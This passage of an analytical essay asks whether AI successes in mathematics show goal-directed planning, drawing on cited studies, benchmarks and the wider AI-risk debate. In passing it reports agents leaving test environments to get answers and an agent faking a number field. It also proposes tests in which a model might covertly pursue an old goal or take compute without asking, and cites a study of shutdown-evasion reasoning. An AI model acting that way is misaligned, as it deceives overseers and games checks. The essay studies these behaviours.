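The Fermat run as a whole meets Soares's criterion, but much of its persistence came from Prove2Me's records. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, roughly 6,000 times what even a model with a million-token context could read at once, so no agent could have held the whole project in its context. Repetition in the finished proof is a sign of this. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and more than 300 files redeclare the same basic lemma.

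The failed attempts are the closest we have to a test of what the agents could do without such a record. In those attempts, the agents resembled the one Ngo described in 2021, which reasons well for a few hours but forgets what it is doing after a week. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind Prove2Me, concludes that agents' working environments matter as much as the models. That is plausible, but nobody has published a comparison that measures the two effects. Chen and colleagues say their results from smaller projects can't separate the effect of the platform from that of newer models, and that doing so would require changing only the platform.

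If the record did make the difference, a model's forgetting offers less safety than Ngo hoped, because a shared list of open tasks can supply the missing memory without further training. Anyone who relies on forgetting as a safeguard would also have to prevent people and the model from keeping such a list.

But a list cannot pursue a goal by itself. In the Gauss project of 2025, people decided what to add when a step failed. In the Fermat run, agents wrote nearly all the statements on the list, judged which were false and chose new routes. The model did the planning, and the platform kept each decision available to the next agent. Together they did what Soares says a long task requires, but this is much weaker evidence that any single agent wanted to prove the theorem for eleven days, since an agent could have picked up the goal from the platform each time it started.

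Some agents seemed to care about the result. When the platform marked Mazur's theorem as proved, three agents noted it within 25 seconds of one another, and one wrote that it was "the milestone the whole day was about". But the shared plan had made the theorem a priority, so the comment may reflect what that agent had read in the plan. Deleting the goal from the plan partway through a run would help settle this.

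### Does the pursuit stay inside the problem?

Nothing in the published timeline of the Fermat run shows an agent pursuing anything other than the proof and an accurate report of it. The agents did think about the people who would read their reports. When someone on the team asked excitedly whether the whole theorem was now formalized, one agent reasoned that its reply should prevent "over-claiming to colleagues" and said that an independent check was still to come. The agent was planning over outcomes outside mathematics when it predicted what its words would lead people to believe, though it used the prediction to be more honest.

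The run also bears on Gillen's argument that research teaches a system to notice whatever it lacks and get it. The Fermat agents did this constantly, building the theories they needed when Mathlib lacked them. But the only things they are known to have lacked were mathematics and working Lean code, so the run doesn't show what they would have done if they had needed more computing power.

LeanMarathon gives even less evidence about this, because its agents had no internet access and could change only the parts of the file assigned to them. They had hardly any way to act outside the problem, so even their worst behaviour, such as faking a number field, stayed within it. In 2026 some other AI agents left their test environments to get answers. The Fermat agents had less to gain from doing so, since nobody had yet written a complete formal proof for them to copy.

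## Can AI choose questions and build theory?

The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem chose their own lemmas and routes, but people had given them the theorem. People also chose the problem, or the list of problems, in nearly all of AI's other successes in mathematics. Choosing a question requires judging how valuable an answer would be before anyone has it, so research may depend most on planning at this step.

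### Three candidate questions

Suppose a mathematician has three questions in mind and time for only one. For each, let *p* be her chance of answering it, *V* the value of an answer, *F* the value of what she would learn by failing, and *c* the cost. She measures the last three in months of work, so a value of 10 means that she would work ten months for the answer. Her expected gain is

*p* · *V* + (1 − *p*) · *F* − *c*

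| Question | *p* | *V* | *F* | *c* | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A routine extension of a known theorem | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6.0 |
| The smallest case that known techniques can't handle | 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 4 | 8.8 |
| A famous conjecture | 0.02 | 500 | 5 | 12 | 2.9 |

She should choose the smallest hard case because its expected gain is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 8 − 4 = 8.8. If she ignored what failure would teach her, she would calculate a gain of only 4 and choose the routine extension. She is planning over possible outcomes, including what she will know if she fails.

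The ranking also depends on the cost of each attempt. If every attempt cost a hundredth as much, the famous conjecture would rank first, with a gain of 14.8. A solver with enough budget to try all three questions doesn't have to choose among them, as in OpenAI's run of about 4,000 problems, but someone still has to supply the questions.

The mathematician could also pick the second question without estimating anything. Litt habitually looks for the smallest example that his techniques can't handle, and someone who had succeeded with that habit for years might just find such examples attractive. The formula would explain why the habit works, but she wouldn't be using it to choose. If a colleague had already explained why the known techniques fail on this case, another failure would teach her nothing. A planner would then switch to the routine extension, while someone following the habit might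 still pick the second question.

### From AM to self-play

Douglas Lenat's program AM, completed in 1976, was an early attempt to automate a sense of interest. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for extending them and judging the results. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each by how interesting it seemed, and always did the highest-scoring one next.

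One rule recommended examining the extreme cases of any interesting function. AM had a function that gives a number's divisors, so it examined numbers with very few. Those with exactly two divisors are the primes, and those with exactly three, such as 4, 9 and 25, are the squares of primes. AM had reached the concept of primes, which is central to mathematics, without predicting its uses. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

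But AM proved no theorems, and it eventually ran out of interesting things to do. Lenat had written all its rules himself. He and John Seely Brown later argued that AM worked partly because it was written in Lisp, a programming language in which small changes to a program often produce something mathematically meaningful.

Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, looked for inequalities between numerical properties of networks. It kept a new upper bound only if the bound held for every stored network and was tighter than all the earlier bounds for at least one of them. Suppose a property of one network equals 5 and the existing bounds give 7 and 9. Graffiti would keep a new bound that gives 6 if it held for all the other stored networks, but a bound that gives 8 would also have to be the tightest for some other network. This rule doesn't measure how useful a conjecture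 will be, but Graffiti still produced conjectures that interested mathematicians. In 1988, Fan Chung proved its conjecture that the average distance between points in a connected network is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no links between them.

Some newer systems pose their own theorems to prove. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) analyses a method in which one agent, the conjecturer, proposes theorems and another, the prover, improves by trying to prove them. The paper treats theorems as points in a network, with links between those that have similar meanings, and the conjecturer moves at random from one theorem to a neighbouring one. Chen and Li prove that if the network is well connected, this is enough for the number of proved theorems to grow exponentially. If the number doubled every round, for example,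 ten rounds would turn 1,000 theorems into about a million.

A system can therefore pose and prove theorems indefinitely without having any particular theorem as its goal. But conjecturers tend to produce artificially complicated theorems that are not fundamental. Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity and a conjecturer designed to increase it. This should reduce repetition, but a collection of theorems can be diverse without being interesting, just as Lehman and Stanley's robots could do something new by wandering off into empty space.

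### PatternMiner

Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *PatternMiner*, describe a system that starts from a broad question and looks for precise conjectures. A language model runs the whole process:

1. A person supplies an objective, such as finding out when certain numbers are zero, along with a budget and suggested reading.
2. The agent turns part of the objective into a prediction task and computes examples with mathematical software.
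3. It trains a small model, such as a set of decision trees, to make the predictions.
4. It examines the trained model to find out which quantities the predictions depend on, and uses them to write a conjecture.
5. It searches the literature to see whether the conjecture is already known, and considers whether settling it would clarify or rule out anything that mathematicians are working on.
6. It searches for counterexamples. If it finds any, it revises the conjecture or trains another small model on them.
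7. It can try to prove the conjecture at any point, and every proof goes through an adversarial review.

In one run, for example, the agent studied Kronecker coefficients. Each coefficient depends on three ways of writing a number *n* as a sum. The small models learned to predict which coefficients are zero, mainly from the largest term in each sum. From this the agent recovered a known rule. Subtracting the largest term of each sum from *n* gives three numbers, and if one of them is greater than the other two combined, the coefficient is zero. For 10 = 8 + 2 = 7 + 3 = 4 + 4 + 2, the numbers are 2, 3 and 6, so the coefficient is zero. The agent then tested a similar rule for the two largest terms, but counterexamples refuted it.

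Zeng and colleagues tried PatternMiner on five problems from a well-known survey by Richard Stanley. All five are in algebraic combinatorics, where mathematicians try to interpret algebraic quantities as counts.

| Subject | Sessions | New results | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert structure constants | 61 | A limit on one kind of test for zeros, and an inequality that settles two recent conjectures | Rediscovered two known conditions |
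| Kronecker coefficients | 17 | None | Rediscovered known bounds and refuted a guess |
| Row sums of character tables | 33 | A formula and an efficient algorithm | Refuted a guess |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | 62 | Restrictions on how a conjecture could fail in its next unsettled case | OpenAI later settled the whole conjecture |
| Monomial immanants | 32 | A theorem that extends a known result to more cases | None |

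Researchers intervened at a decisive point in the work on Schubert structure constants, which count geometric arrangements. A constant of zero means that an arrangement is impossible. One way to detect a zero is to keep only some of the dimensions and check whether the simplified conditions contradict one another. The agent kept looking for zeros that a test could detect only by keeping five dimensions, then six, then seven. The researchers told it to look for a construction that works for every size, and this led to a proof that no fixed number of dimensions is enough to detect every zero. As in the Grothendieck project, the agent kept collecting examples until people asked what the examples had in common.

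PatternMiner chose many smaller questions for itself. Its agents often changed the question or restricted a hard problem to more manageable cases. They may have predicted which version they could solve, or they may have drifted towards easy questions, as Aletheia did when an Erdős problem was ambiguous. The fifth step of the procedure requires a forecast of a conjecture's value, but Zeng and colleagues wrote that step. The method also needs a subject in which software can compute many examples.

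### Can a formula recognise an interesting theorem?

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested how far a learned sense of interest can go without any forecasting. The study uses theorems from Mathlib that people have singled out by marking them as main results, putting them on lists of important theorems, or giving them a name. Each theorem gets a score

*I*(*x*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ · φₖ(*x*)

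Here φₖ(*x*) measures a feature of the theorem *x*, such as the length of its statement or proof, and *w*ₖ is the weight that best fits people's past choices.

Given one theorem that people marked as a main result and one they did not, both from the same subfield, the formula ranked the marked one higher 78% of the time. A language model that saw only the statements scored 76%, and combining the two gave 81%. For listed and named theorems, the formula reached 83%. Adding data on how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions.

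People's choices also had a lot in common. A single set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the formula's advantage over chance for each of the three kinds of choice. These weights favour theorems, like Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proofs are long compared with their statements and draw on many earlier results.

A weighted sum involves no planning, so the study supports the idea that taste can work without it. However, several of the most useful features describe the proof, which a mathematician doesn't have yet when choosing a question. The formula could help a self-play system decide which of its theorems to keep, but it would help less in deciding which statements to try to prove. It also covers only theorems, whereas new theories depend on definitions.

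### Tests of research judgement

Other researchers have tested whether AI can judge projects before anyone carries them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, then ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher confidently scored at least two points apart.

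The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nearly all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Those two were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the gap arises because models often focused on how well each proposal answered the research question in its prompt, although the instructions told judges not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, the model chose correctly in only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same prompt, which is worse than guessing. Removing the prompt raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so poor taste doesn't explain the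 whole gap.

The human figure of 77% is also uncertain. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues call the 77% an imperfect estimate because it often compares scores from two people who each rated only one of the proposals. A reader of *TASTE* objected on LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

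These results transfer only partly to mathematics. The value of a safety proposal can depend on risks from AI systems that don't exist yet, so human opinion is the only available standard. A mathematician, by contrast, can try a question with little effort, see whether it leads anywhere, and check the answer. Gangloff's results also suggest that mathematicians agree more in their taste than the safety researchers did, which would make that taste easier to learn. But TASTE is closer to the decision a researcher faces, because it concerns work that nobody has done.

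Tests in other fields suggest that AI does better once someone has fixed the question:

- In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents tried to improve models' scores on safety benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and starting from the researchers' ideas did not help.
- *TasteVal* (2026) finds that the best model designs experiments better than human experts when the research problem is given.
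- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design studies better than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computing with the papers published in those areas the following year. The AI was better at identifying the directions researchers were pursuing than at turning those directions into the approaches they went on to use. But the test scores proposals on how closely they resemble what researchers did, so a better approach than theirs would lower the score.

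More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. A planner that can foresee the consequences of a choice should choose better when it has longer to work them out. Fable 5's score on TASTE rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most. But *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests choices at forks in long tasks, finds that a larger reasoning budget makes no difference. It suggests that the evidence needed to choose well may appear only in the later work. If so, forecasting at the fork would not be enough, and a good researcher would have to try an approach and be willing to abandon it.

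### Is inventing concepts the real test?

Some people on LessWrong have argued that even a proof of a famous theorem is little evidence of general intelligence. On this view, much of mathematics is manipulating symbols within a subject that people have already organised, and a machine can achieve a lot by doing more of this or by applying a known idea where nobody had tried it. Originating a mathematical concept requires something else, so it would be fairly strong evidence of general intelligence. It would be a surprising and alarming sign if mathematicians took many new concepts directly from a model's reasoning and built further theory on them.

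The person who made this argument also acknowledged that "mathematical research" covers everything from routine lemmas to new theories, so success at some of it doesn't imply success at the rest. "A new concept that mathematicians find interesting" may be similarly broad, since some such concepts may be easy to find. AM's route to the primes illustrates how little it can take to find a useful concept, although Lenat already knew what he hoped to see.

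Another participant doubted that training could produce this ability. Lean can check a proof, but nothing comparable can check whether a framework such as category theory is useful, so reinforcement learning would have no score to work with. The same person thought it very speculative that reasoning models would solve problems like the Riemann hypothesis. That forecast was too pessimistic, since Claude has now helped solve such problems, but the point about scores doesn't depend on it.

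How much a definition simplifies existing mathematics could substitute for a check. Gangloff describes pure mathematics as a search for a minimal framework from which people can rebuild the existing subject. A ten-line definition that shortens thirty proofs by four lines each saves 110 lines overall. But an abbreviation for a common phrase can save as much without explaining anything, and a framework useful mainly for future questions may save nothing at first. Gangloff notes that any single measure of this kind has obvious counterexamples.

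By early December 2026, mathematicians had not clearly adopted any definition or theory invented by an AI. Gangloff wrote in early November that the year's AI results had all pursued fixed objectives within a fairly fixed conceptual framework. The Riemann proof, which came later that month, may contain a new technique, but people have had little time to extract it. The closest case to adoption is mathematicians' use of methods related to the unit distance proof.

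A few months is a short time for a concept to spread, and even Thurston's specialist colleagues needed time to appreciate his geometric conjecture. Other AI proofs may also turn out to contain new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom say that AI has solved two other famous Erdős problems, numbers 146 and 183, which had been the subject of many papers. Bloom considers these solutions and the unit distance result a turning point in AI's ability to do meaningful research.

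People could rarely prove a hard theorem without inventing a new concept, so a proof used to be good evidence of one. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis argues that AI has broken this connection. He distinguishes "official" mathematics, in which an argument is either valid or not, from the "secret" mathematics of intuition that people use to extend the official kind. Bessis received credit for proving a case of a major conjecture, but he regards two definitions he devised along the way as the real innovation. A machine might prove the same theorem by another route without producing comparable definitions.

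### Who decides what matters?

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces a declaration about this change that 25 Fields Medallists published on 11 September 2026. The misalignment is between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians, not between an AI's goals and people's. The medallists say that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding. Famous problems were useful landmarks because solving one reliably brought new insights, which the community then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists warn that rapidly producing true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground" and that AI's ideas will never come fully alive unless willing mathematicians develop them.

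*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) similarly distinguishes two models of progress. In the checklist model, mathematics advances by settling problems that people have designated as important. In the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended and depends partly on human purposes and experience. An AI could complete the whole checklist without ever choosing a question. If the medallists are right about understanding, much of the work of mathematics would still be undone.

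Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks people should take responsibility for what counts as good research. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) focuses on what mathematicians want to happen rather than what will happen. He argues that all true theorems are equally true and most have no direct application, so their significance comes from the value people give them. Mathematicians may therefore change what they reward if proofs become easy to produce, just as appraisers would lower the price of gold if someone discovered alchemy. Braverman thinks AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*".

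This argument is about who has the authority to choose questions, and it gives little evidence about whether AI could choose them well. In the example of the three questions, the chance of success and the cost are facts that a machine could estimate, while the value of an answer is for people to decide. A machine could still predict the values people would choose, as Gangloff's formula does to some extent. Braverman's argument does not imply that such predictions will stay poor. Etingof and Gerovitch expect that mathematicians will still have to formulate and prioritise questions, but allow that AI may eventually do this better too.

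A machine can help choose a research question without lasting aims of its own if people decide what is valuable and the machine only makes estimates. But this division is hard to maintain, because what mathematicians value depends partly on what they read. A system rewarded whenever mathematicians like its questions could earn more reward by learning their taste or by changing it.

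## What observations would settle the question?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis drew opposite reactions from people who study AI risk. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" because people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. In 2021 he was fine with an AI proving it before the world ends. The two remarks are consistent, since a warning sign is useful only if it appears before the disaster.

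Yudkowsky says that until November, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to be easy for it. This explanation is harder to apply to a problem that people had singled out decades earlier. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. The uranium is not weapons-grade, but the process that made it may be able to enrich it further.

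Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that AI research will soon speed up but considers it lucky that superhuman research arrived before broad real-world autonomy, because AI may be able to automate safety research before it is too dangerous to trust. Snider notes that Claude did not persuade Levent Alpöge to pick an easier problem, and that there is no report of it breaking into a university's computers to look for someone else's proof. The lack of a reported break-in is weak evidence about Claude's inclinations, because Snider also expects that new security measures would have stopped one.

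One commenter asked what "broad real-world autonomy" means, and how research differs from it apart from not needing a robot. Another replied that the good news depends on whether an automated safety researcher would have anything to find. This commenter suspects that only weak alignment exists, and that it will fail the first time a superintelligence has a strong reason to defeat it. In that case, an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would help people build more powerful AI without helping them control it.

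The order may not have been luck, either. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2027, AI would be better than any top mathematician at proving or disproving arbitrary statements within 30 days. It expected reliable computer-using agents significantly later, because reinforcement learning works best when answers are easy to check. If this explanation is right, the gap will close as companies find easy ways to check other kinds of work. Epoch AI doubted that AI would soon automate all AI research, much of which needs experiments.

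Yudkowsky's argument is about what training can teach, and Snider's is about which abilities came first, so neither depends on how Claude found the proof. Other observations are needed to show whether the work required consequentialist planning.

### Why the record is hard to interpret

AI companies train their leading models to prove theorems, write software, use tools and work for hours as agents. If such a model plans when it proves a theorem, the planning may come from the agent training rather than from the mathematics. Even specialised provers now get this training, as the subtitle of *daVinci-Prover* (2026), *Agent-Native Mid-Training for Formal Theorem Proving*, indicates. Supporters of the consequentialism claim would expect these models to plan, but so would anyone who knew about their agent training.

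People also usually supplied the question and often encouraged the model to continue. A model that never has to decide what to work on has little opportunity to show whether it would plan that decision. If it behaves like a tool, it may do so because it has no aims of its own or because people chose its work for it.

### Six tests

The tests below would remove some of these difficulties. The expected results are inferences from each side's arguments. The middle column applies to the strong form of the claim, that capable thinking always involves planning.

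| Test | Expected if capable thinking needs planning | Expected if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Train a strong prover only on mathematics, then give it planning tasks from elsewhere, stated formally | It plans much better than a weak prover | It plans no better than a weak prover |
| Run the same model with and without a scaffold that makes it retry | It drops failed approaches and returns to the problem even without the scaffold | It can solve hard problems but gives up after a setback unless the scaffold restarts it |
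| Let it choose its own problems for months | It spends early weeks on tools that are useful only much later | It moves to whatever resembles its last success |
| Change what counts as success midway | It quickly drops work that no longer helps | It continues with familiar methods |
| Look inside the model for representations of future steps | Altering its representation of a later lemma changes the steps that prepare for it | Its representations cover only the next few words, or have no effect |
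| Train it on knowledge up to 1911 and ask for general relativity | Any model that succeeds also shows planning in the other tests | A model can succeed without showing planning in the other tests |

The scaffold test would require researchers to choose the problems beforehand and give both versions the same budget. Google DeepMind's comparison of Deep Think and Aletheia did neither. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) develops a statistical theory of which parts of a proving system most affect its chance of success, which could help researchers decide which parts to remove. In 2023 one of Soares's critics predicted that most real-world agency would come from scaffolds that prompt for it rather than from the language model.

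In the free-choice test, researchers could also leave spare computing power within reach but require the model to ask before using it. If Gillen is right that research teaches a system to get whatever it lacks, a capable enough model would sometimes use the computing power without asking.

Psychologists already test for goal-directed behaviour by changing incentives. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) lists one such test, instrumental devaluation, which is used with people and animals. In a typical version, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then feeds it until it no longer wants that food. A rat that was pressing to get the food presses less, while one that was acting from habit keeps pressing.

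In a mathematical version of the test, researchers could tell a model two weeks into a month-long project that someone has already proved its target theorem, and ask it to prove a different one. The model might switch, continue out of habit, or claim to have switched while secretly working on the old theorem. The last result would be the most worrying, because it would show an aim that the user could no longer change.

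Demis Hassabis proposed the 1911 test of general intelligence, which asks whether a model trained only on text from before 1912 could find general relativity, the theory Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. To find general relativity, the model would have to invent a framework, which AI has not clearly done in mathematics. However, success alone would not show how the model did it, and a prompt that described the theory would give the model much of the question it was supposed to formulate. Failure might only reflect a lack of training data, because far less text survives from before 1912 than companies use to train current models.

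### What training on mathematics does elsewhere

No published experiment seems to have trained a strong prover on nothing but mathematics. The nearest ones begin with a language model that has already read a wide range of text, then give it further training only on mathematics. The results depend on the kind of training:

- In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning on one mathematics dataset also improved at other reasoning tasks and at nearly all the non-reasoning ones. Models trained to copy worked solutions often got worse at tasks that didn't involve reasoning.
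- *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise finds that reinforcement learning preserves general skills better than copying solutions does, but that the gains outside mathematics remain limited.
- *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes planning among its tests of models trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, and argues that the apparently contradictory findings can be reconciled.

Better scores elsewhere need not come from better planning, since a model could simply have become more careful.

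*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes how specialisation made a theorem prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, less agentic. The general model it was built from called software tools correctly 89.4% of the time on a standard test. After heavy training on formal mathematics, the figure was close to zero. The researchers then trained the prover on just 100 records of an agent working in Lean, none of which used general-purpose tools. Its score on one part of the test rose from 4.6% to 83.8%, and the share of undergraduate-level theorems it could prove within 32 attempts rose from 21.5% to 25.8%.

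The specialised prover shows that a model can prove theorems even though it almost always fails to use tools. That counts against versions of the claim that treat tool use as part of capable thinking, although calling a tool correctly takes little planning. The quick recovery of tool use suggests that the ability was dormant, so builders who want a non-agentic prover cannot assume it will stay non-agentic after further training.

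Another experiment bears on whether rewarding correct answers makes a model seek power. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, from different points in its later training. Each version responded to the same 76 prompts on subjects such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether each response contained reasoning of that kind.

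| Stage of training | Responses with such reasoning, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After copying example answers | 19 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 29 |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 35 |
| Final model | 9 |

The number peaked early and ended below where it started. It should have kept rising if rewarding correct answers steadily strengthened the desire for power. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model also ended lower, at 22% compared with 36%.

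These results cover only a small model's written responses, not a capable model's actions. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses at the peak, so the height of the peak is uncertain. Every response was also cut off at 1,024 tokens. If the later versions had learned to reason for longer, some of their responses may have ended before reaching a decision.

### Measuring goal-directedness

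A theorem prover may fail because it lacks skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. Everitt and colleagues separate the two by comparing a model's result with what it could achieve by using all its abilities:

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*₁ − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the model's actual result, *R*₀ is what random choices would achieve, and *R*₁ is what full use of its abilities would achieve. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, its score is 2/3.

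The researchers estimated *R*₁ by testing each skill separately. In the tower task, for example, the model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement contained a random error. They tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but measured each only once before building its towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained far below what its abilities allowed.

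Soares treats poor performance at long tasks and an apparent lack of desires as one fact. These results show that a model can have a skill without applying it, so a model that can do each part of a task may still not pursue the whole. But the models applied their skills less on larger tasks, which is what Soares would expect of systems that don't yet want much. Researchers could test newer provers the same way by asking for each lemma separately, then for the whole theorem, and comparing the results. This test would measure only pursuit of the assigned goal, so it would not detect a hidden one.

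Behaviour can also mislead an observer about why a system acts. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through simple mazes. When a locked door blocked the way to the exit, the model got the key and reached the exit every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. The researchers suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress.

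An observer who saw only the second maze might conclude that the model was gathering resources in case it needed them. Observers could make the same mistake about a mathematical agent that takes extra computing power, since it may only be copying what agents do in its training text. Removing any possible use for the resource, as the researchers did with the door, would help show whether the agent is planning or copying.

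Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. The model may therefore have been trying to reach the exit with a wrong idea of the layout. Similarly, a prover that follows a hopeless route may have a clear goal but a false belief about a lemma.

### Looking for plans inside the model

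A language model writes one token at a time, but its internal activity may already represent a word it will write later. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this planning only if the representation causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words in between so that that word fits. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar definition.

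A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that internal features for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote "an". Switching them off made "an" less likely. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest chose "an" reliably.

The same models did worse at rhyming couplets. The larger ones often settled on a rhyme early but showed little sign of adapting the rest of the line to suit it. Earlier work found longer-range planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line that led up to it.

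Researchers can sometimes read a future word from a model's activity even though the model doesn't use that information. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) predicted the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in large models from three families. When they replaced that activity with activity from a run that led to a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect on the largest Qwen and Llama models, because those models used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme. Researchers looking for plans in a theorem prover would therefore have to change its activity as well as read it.

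The most relevant study for mathematics, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested models that write out their reasoning on 12 kinds of task, including three sets of mathematics problems. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times. Predictions of the answer from the model's internal activity were no better than chance until it had nearly finished counting, then became more than 90% accurate. Xu and colleagues conclude that models mostly plan only a short way ahead.

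The counting result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person with a perfect plan for counting the digits would not know the answer in advance either. Trying to predict the model's next words is a fairer test, and it also showed limited foresight, except in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that how far ahead models planned depended on the task. They planned a short distance ahead when following a grammar and further when they had to find a path.

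In Arghal and colleagues' mazes, a decoder could read the model's next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned. The best decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing, so the model represented something about later moves. But replacing the model's activity did not reliably change its behaviour, and the researchers could not establish that it used this information.

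Plans that cover a few words or moves are far too short to organise a proof with thousands of lemmas. Any plan for such a proof is probably in the model's written reasoning, or develops as the model writes. These studies also used models much weaker than the ones that solved famous problems. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, and they suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage it, because the model then has to continue from its own earlier choices. To apply their conditions to a proof, researchers would change the model's representation of a later lemma and check whether the model prepared for that lemma differently.

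### A result that both sides expected

Bayes' rule gives the effect of an observation on someone's belief in a claim. If *H* is the claim that capable thinking needs planning and *E* is the observation, then

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) · P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) · P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) · P(not *H*)]

Suppose someone starts 50% confident in *H*. The probabilities below are only illustrative, and the last two rows assume that someone has built a prover that was trained only on mathematics and can solve hard open problems.

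| Observation | Probability if *H* is true | Probability if *H* is false | Confidence in *H* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% |
| The mathematics-only prover shows no planning elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.6 | 14% |
| The mathematics-only prover plans well elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.4 | 69% |

For the second row, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%.

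The first row stays at 50% even though the proof was a great surprise to forecasters, who a week earlier had expected it in about 2035. People who had expected slow progress should now expect faster progress. But Ngo and Yudkowsky had both accepted in 2021 that an AI might prove the hypothesis, so the proof gives neither of them much reason to change their mind about planning.

The size of the change also depends on which version of the claim a person holds. Yudkowsky allowed for a superhuman formal prover that isn't agentic. Someone who agrees with him might give the second row a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and their confidence would then fall only to 45%. The mathematics-only prover would therefore be a much more severe test of the strong claim than of Yudkowsky's.

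### Claims that no observation could refute

Some versions of the consequentialism claim are compatible with any result of the tests in the table. One is the claim that a system that solves long, difficult problems wants something in the behaviorist sense, because solving such a problem counts as wanting something in that sense. A devaluation test could count against the further claim that such a system will have aims its users can't change.

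No AI so far is a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's version of the claim, which allows the planner to be anywhere in a system's history, because every AI so far has had human planners in its history.

A claim about "sufficiently capable" thinking can't be refuted unless someone says how capable is sufficient. Supporters can respond to each harmless success by saying the task turned out to be shallow, as Yudkowsky did with Go. Critics can also protect their view by attributing every sign of planning to the prompt, the scaffold or imitation of human text.

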